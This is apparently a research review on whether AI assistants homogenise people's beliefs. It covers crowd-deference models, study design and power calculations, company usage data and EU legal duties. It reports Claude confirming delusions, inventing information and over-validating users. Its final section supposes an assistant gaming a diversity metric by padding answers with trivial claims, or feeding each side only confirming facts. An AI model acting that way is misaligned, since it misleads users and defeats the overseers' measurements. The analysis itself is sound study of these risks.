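Early results were also misleading. The AI gave teams at every level of expertise a head start, but teams that could explore 15 of the 20 decisions on their own often finished worse than they would have without AI, because they stopped exploring too soon. Teams that could explore only 5 kept a small benefit to the end.

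Fazelpour and colleagues also tried two remedies. An AI that picked at random from the top tenth of teams helped only with separable problems. An AI that worked out the best single change for each team helped with nearly all kinds of problem and often preserved diversity. But this personalized AI knew every detail of a team's work and predicted the effect of each change perfectly, which no real assistant can do. The simulated teams also recognized bad advice immediately, so it only wasted their time. Real people can believe bad advice, and a personalized assistant might reinforce mistakes they already make. The model leaves out both dangers, so it supports personalized advice only where people can check the results.

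### Following the same label

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) focus on false beliefs in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*. They modelled social media users who judge, one after another, whether a news story is true. Each user has a private impression and sees the judgments of earlier users and an AI's verdict, which is the same for everyone.

If the AI is at least as accurate as a single user's impression, a rational first user follows it regardless of their own impression. The next user therefore learns nothing from the first user's judgment and follows the AI too, as does everyone after them. A thousand users may then agree that a story is true based only on one AI verdict. If the AI is less accurate than users' impressions, early users sometimes contradict it, and their judgments give later users new information.

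Suppose users' own impressions are right 70% of the time. A crowd that always follows the AI is right exactly when the AI is right. A crowd that gives the AI less weight than a private impression is right 89% of the time when the AI is right and 62% of the time when it is wrong. Always following the AI is better overall only if the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time. The threshold is higher if spreading a falsehood does more harm than missing a truth.

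Real people were less deferential than the model's rational users. Lu and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 judgments. In two-thirds of the sequences, participants saw an AI's verdict. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's own impressions only about 51.5%, so under the model everyone would follow the AI. But the average person gave the AI's verdict about half as much weight as their own impression, though more than three times as much as another person's judgment. Only about 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression. Their independence probably made people somewhat less accurate, since their impressions were little better than guesses.

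In simulations, giving each user a verdict from a different AI made crowds more accurate. When some users were trusting and others sceptical, accuracy rose from 85% to 99% with a strong AI and from 77% to 88% with a weak one. These gains depend on the AIs making independent mistakes. Assistants from different companies often give similar answers, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller.

### When people and an assistant learn from each other

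The AI in that model never learns from its users, but Qiu and colleagues studied one that does. In their mathematical model, an assistant and a group of people estimate an unknown quantity, and everyone takes a new, imprecise measurement in each round. The assistant also learns from the people's opinions, and they learn from its answer. But each side treats what it hears from the other as independent evidence, so people count their own opinions again when those opinions come back to them through the assistant.

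The group fails to converge on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N is the number of people plus one for the assistant. λ₁ is the weight the assistant gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the assistant's answer. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it.

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.12. For every unit of confidence in the assistant's answer, each person gains 0.12 units. The assistant counts 0.12 of that from each of them, so 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44 units return to it, although nobody has measured anything new. After 20 loops, one unit has become about 1,470. New measurements add only a fixed amount per round, so they soon have little effect, and the group stays close to its early estimate. If both weights are 0.05, only a quarter of each unit returns, so the repeated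 evidence fades and the group's estimate comes to depend mainly on the measurements.

With 100 people, the threshold is a weight of only 0.1 on each side, but this result depends heavily on how the assistant combines opinions. If it treats the average of 100 opinions as one piece of evidence, λ₁ is 0.01, and the group fails only if people give the assistant's answer a weight above 1, trusting it more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

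The same thing happens if the trust weights differ between people and change slowly, as long as their combined effect stays above the threshold. But if people become suspicious and the product drops below 1 for good, the old evidence fades and the group can recover.

People in the model also keep checking for themselves, but they never suspect that the assistant is repeating their own views. A real person whose measurements kept pointing to 10 while everyone else insisted on 9 might well investigate, but people in the model just give their measurements less and less relative weight. Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from human opinions, could counteract the loop.

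A "false" belief here is any belief that is not exactly true. The theorem does not give the size of the error, and the average of 100 unbiased measurements is usually close to the truth even in the first round. The group might therefore lock in 9.9 when the true value is 10. Large errors are more likely if everyone starts with the same bias, but that is a problem with or without an assistant. The model is a good explanation of how a group could become far too confident, but a weaker explanation of how it could become badly wrong. The WildChat evidence for such a loop is mixed.

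### When more diversity does harm

Rewarding an assistant for diversity can lead it to spread false claims. Suppose a parent asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism. One assistant accurately answers that it does not, while another gives both claims equal space. The Hill–Shannon diversity of the claims is 1 for the first answer and 2 for the second, so the second scores better. The second answer is an example of false balance, in which a refuted or very weak claim gets as much space as a well-supported one. Equal shares may be a reasonable target for opinions about a tax, but not for answers to a factual question that the evidence has settled.

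The diversity prediction theorem shows that an assistant can increase disagreement and still make a group less accurate. If two parents both know that children do 10 hours of homework, and an assistant persuades one of them that it is 14, the variance of their estimates rises from 0 to 4. Their average squared error rises from 0 to 8. The added variance offsets only half of that, so the squared error of their average estimate rises from 0 to 4.

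Page champions diversity but does not think every new perspective helps. An engineer who wants to reduce a car's fuel use will probably get good ideas from thinking about the weight of its parts, but not their colour. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that arrangements that keep researchers' methods diverse can also stop them from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. If agreement had taken even longer after Warren and Marshall's discovery, ulcer patients would have had worse treatment for more years.

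### Questions without a true answer

The theorem requires a true value, and many questions have none that everybody accepts. For example, whether homework reduces children's sleep is a question of fact, but how much sleep a better maths grade is worth is a question of value. Some philosophers think that questions of value have true answers too, but researchers still have no accepted answer to score people against.

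Neither agreement nor disagreement about values is a mistake in itself. Qiu and colleagues point out that a population can still converge on harmful values, and give slavery and racism as examples. Agreement can also be an improvement, as it was when most people came to reject slavery and opinion dispersion fell.

Researchers can instead check whether the facts behind people's opinions are right, and whether people know the main arguments on the other side. If parents come to oppose homework because an assistant wrongly told them that it halves children's sleep, researchers have reason to distrust their agreement. If the parents have the facts right, understand the case for homework and still oppose it, the fall in dispersion isn't evidence of harm.

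### Which accuracy figures a diversity metric needs

For questions with numerical answers, researchers should report people's average squared error and the crowd's squared error alongside the variance of their opinions. By the theorem, any two of these figures determine the third, but the variance alone determines neither error.

A group's overall accuracy may not show how much it depends on its assistant. Suppose, in the model by Lu and colleagues, that the AI is right 90% of the time and users' own impressions are right 70% of the time. A crowd that always follows the AI is also right 90% of the time, but it corrects none of the AI's mistakes. A crowd that gives the AI less weight than a private impression is right about 86% of the time and corrects 62% of the AI's mistakes. Researchers should therefore report people's accuracy separately for questions that the assistant gets right and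 questions that it gets wrong.

When a metric describes an assistant's text, someone has to judge how well the evidence supports each claim. If only supported claims counted, both answers about the vaccine would have a Hill–Shannon diversity of 1, so false balance would no longer raise the score. The score still wouldn't penalize the misleading answer, so researchers also need the share of each answer that goes to unsupported claims, which is 0% for the accurate assistant and 50% for the other.

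## What kind of study could show that assistants narrow belief?

To show that assistants narrow belief, a study would have to record the answers an assistant gives people, measure the same people's opinions months later, and compare them with people who got their information elsewhere. Most existing experiments cover a single conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), for example, people stated a belief, exchanged at least three messages with a model trying to change it, and stated the belief again. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes a two-wave experiment that also tested whether people's positions on issues shifted, but its chatbot, unlike ordinary assistants, played a supporter of a political party.

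### Five groups of parents

Suppose researchers recruit several thousand parents and choose ten questions that schools are debating, such as whether to abolish homework. Over six months the parents look into the questions one at a time. The researchers assign each parent at random to one of five groups.

| Group | How the parents look into a question | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | They write down their thoughts without looking anything up | The baseline for all the other groups |
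| Web search | They use a search engine without AI summaries | With the unaided group: the effect of looking things up |
| One assistant | They all use the same assistant, with its memory off | With the web search group: the effect of using an assistant instead of a search engine |
| Assistant with memory | They use the same assistant, with its memory on | With the one-assistant group: the effect of memory |
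| Several assistants | Each parent uses one of several companies' assistants, with its memory off | With the one-assistant group: whether a mix of assistants keeps people different |

The unaided parents need a demanding task, because people can change their minds just by thinking hard. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) offers a model, with non-AI tasks that took nearly as much mental effort as talking to a chatbot (6.41 compared with 7.02 on a nine-point scale).

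Web search is the fairer comparison for an assistant, because parents who look up the same facts may come to agree whatever tool they use. If parents who use search converge as much as those who use the assistant, the assistant has no special effect.

A study of one assistant can also overstate how much assistants narrow belief across a whole population. Suppose parents' ratings of a proposal average 5, with a standard deviation of 2. Half the parents use an assistant that argues for a rating of 1, the other half use one that argues for 9, and each parent's rating moves a quarter of the way toward the one their assistant argues for. The standard deviation among the users of each assistant falls by 25%, to 1.5. But one half now averages 4 and the other 6, so the standard deviation for all parents falls by only 10%, to 1.8. If both assistants argued for the same rating, the standard deviation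 for all parents would also fall by 25%.

A single session is too short to test the effect of memory, because the assistant needs time to collect information about its user.

### Linking answers to beliefs

Every parent rates the proposal from 0 to 10, says how certain they are and lists their reasons, both before and after looking into each question. Telephone interviews are probably the safest way to keep AI-written text out of these answers. To detect both kinds of narrowing, the researchers count the distinct reasons each parent gives and measure how much the parents' lists overlap. A few factual questions would show whether parents who agree also have their facts right. Further interviews, up to six months after the last question, would show whether any change lasts.

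The researchers also save what the parents typed, the answers they got and the web pages they opened. They could score the answers as Yao (2026) did in *More Is Not More*. Yao used software to extract each separate opinion from models' answers to 100 open-ended questions, then calculated the average distance between the opinions, the number of distinct kinds of opinion and the Vendi score. Human checkers found 98.2% of a sample of the extractions correct. The software discards factual statements, so the researchers would need to count those separately.

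With these records, researchers could check whether parents who got more varied answers ended up with more reasons. But curious parents might both get more varied answers and think of more reasons on their own. To test the metric, researchers could randomly split the one-assistant group. Half would get answers with two arguments on each side, and half would get answers of the same length with six on each side. If the second version scored higher but the parents' reasons and opinions were equally varied in both halves, the score would lack construct validity as a measure of belief.

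### How many people it would take

Experiments need far more people to detect a small fall in the spread of opinion than to detect a typical persuasion effect. If opinions roughly follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of a sample of n people has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2n). When researchers compare two groups of n people, the logarithm of the ratio between the two standard deviations has a standard error of about 1/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, this logarithm must be 2.8 standard errors from 0 (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). Therefore

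n = (2.8 / ln r)²

where r is the ratio of the standard deviations and ln is the natural logarithm. A 5% fall means that r is 0.95, so each group needs about 3,000 people. A 10% fall requires about 700.

By comparison, about 390 people per group are enough to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in average opinion, which is roughly the effect Jakesch and colleagues found when they tested a biased co-writing assistant. An experiment can therefore be large enough to measure persuasion but much too small to measure homogenization.

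The table applies the formula to four experiments, using only people's final ratings and assuming equal groups where the sizes are unclear. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) includes a longitudinal experiment with about 1,280 people, judging by its statistics, who either talked to a chatbot representing the other political side or discussed cats and dogs with one.

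| Experiment | People per group on one topic | Smallest fall in standard deviation it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | About 640 | 10% |
| Jakesch and colleagues, on social media | About 500 | 12% |
| Rathje and colleagues, on gun control | About 270 | 16% |
| DeliberationBench, on one of its 12 topics | About 255, with 85 in the control group | 22% |

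A study needs fewer people if it measures each person twice. If people's ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ratings reduces the number needed from 3,000 per group to about 1,800.

Asking everyone about ten questions helps more. If opinions on the ten questions were unrelated, 300 people per group would be enough to detect an average fall of 5% across them. In practice, people who agree on one question often agree on others. With a correlation of 0.3 between questions, each group needs about 540 people, or 2,700 for all five groups. That is fewer people than took part in DeliberationBench, although each participant in this study would have much more to do, and some would drop out. The study would measure the average effect but provide little information about any single question.

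Keeping the groups apart for six months would be harder, since many parents already use assistants at home. Suppose using an assistant reduces the standard deviation by 10%. If a fifth of the parents in the assistant group don't use it, and two-fifths of the comparison group use one anyway, the difference between the groups shrinks to about 4%. For a single question, the study would then need about 4,300 people per group instead of 700.

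### Why simulated users are a poor substitute

Having language models play the parents would be much cheaper. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested this idea on 391 people in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each topic, and then rated the statements again. Six models each played every participant, based on the person's demographic details, personality and starting opinions, and read the same comments.

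Five of the six models showed no clear bias in their average final opinion. GPT-5 Mini's average differed from the human average by only 0.01 points on a five-point scale, but its answers for individual people were off by 0.82 points on average. All six models changed their opinions more often than people did, usually by smaller amounts. They also generally gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. When the models had to guess people's starting opinions from the other details, all six failed to reproduce the final opinions.

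These errors would invalidate a study of homogenization, because if simulated people drift towards neutral positions, their opinions will seem to converge whatever the assistant does. Pohl and colleagues also warn of "simulation drift", in which errors build up because each new round starts from opinions the models produced. They tested only one round, so this is a prediction, but it is still a good reason to distrust simulations that run for many rounds.

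Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models played the posters and judged each reply separately. The models were wrong 41–46% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and they agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

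The more a reply's wording differed from the original post, the more likely it was to persuade a person and the less likely it was to persuade a model. If researchers used simulated users to test whether unfamiliar arguments change minds, they might get the direction of the effect wrong. Simulated users are still useful for finding faults in a study's software before real people take part.

### What the companies know

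Researchers can log an assistant's answers by having people use it through the study's own website, but only the companies that run assistants have large records of how people use them in ordinary life. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such data is "concentrated in a handful of labs".

In Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, which includes leading users to false beliefs. They found a severe risk of this kind in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048%. The severe cases included Claude confirming a delusion or inventing information. The 0.048% figure is probably too low, because people rarely come back to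 report what they now believe.

These results do not measure narrowing. If Claude gave a million parents the same accurate argument about homework, none of those conversations would count as a problem. For privacy reasons, Sharma, McCain and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow users over time. They call for interviews, randomized trials and research across several sessions.

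Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of a million conversations, and examined how often Claude praised or validated them excessively. This is evidence about how the assistant behaves, but it doesn't show what users believe afterwards.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic also let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR design their own studies, each of about 250,000 conversations. The studies covered how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them. The Stanford group found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. None of the three studies measured how users' opinions changed.

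The researchers received only categories and totals, not the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that each study used a new random sample and that the company does not yet support research that follows users over time. It also gives an example of why conversations cannot replace interviews. If researchers ask Claude to identify every user's attitude to running, it may classify someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is stationary.

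### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's press release *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

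Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the risks include harm to civic discourse, elections and media pluralism. To qualify, narrower beliefs would presumably have to count as harm to civic discourse. This is open to argument, since *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the Act's risk categories as broad and ambiguous.

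It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. The designation rests on its search function, but the chatbot can answer a parent's question about homework without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess.

The Act may do more for outside researchers than for the companies' own assessments. Vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking visitors away from news sites. Similar access to ChatGPT's data could show what answers people get in ordinary use. To link those answers to beliefs, researchers would still need to survey the same users, with their permission.

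The companies' reports may be less informative. The civil-society groups Liberties and EPD reviewed risk assessments that platforms published under the Act and criticized the lack of data on whether the platforms' countermeasures worked.

### When a metric becomes a training target

A company that has to show it is reducing a risk might train its assistant to score higher on a diversity metric. The assistant could then learn to raise the score without giving people any useful information.

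Suppose an answer about homework makes four useful arguments, with equal weight, so its Hill–Shannon diversity is 4. The assistant then adds, with the same weight, that the word "homework" has eight letters, that some children write in pencil, that schools have classrooms and that paper tears easily. The score doubles to 8. The new claims are true and distinct, so neither a fact-check nor a check for duplicates would catch them, but the parent has learned nothing more about whether to abolish homework. The company could add a test of relevance, though the assistant might then learn to pad its answers with minor points just relevant enough to pass.

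Training for one diversity metric can also hide a loss that the metric doesn't measure. Yao found that giving models detailed fictional identities increased the average distance between their opinions, but reduced the number of opinions per question from 338 to 204. The smaller set did cover more kinds of opinion when Yao compared equal numbers. But a company that trained only for distance would have no reason to notice that about 40% of the opinions had disappeared.

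User ratings would not reliably correct such problems. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. Even the spread of users' opinions would be a bad target, because an assistant could increase it by giving people on each side of a question only the facts that support their view.

Companies can reduce the danger by using some questions and scoring methods only for testing, not for training. Outside researchers could choose these tests and change them regularly. They should also repeat the experiment with parents after a company has trained for a metric, because the score may stop predicting what people believe.
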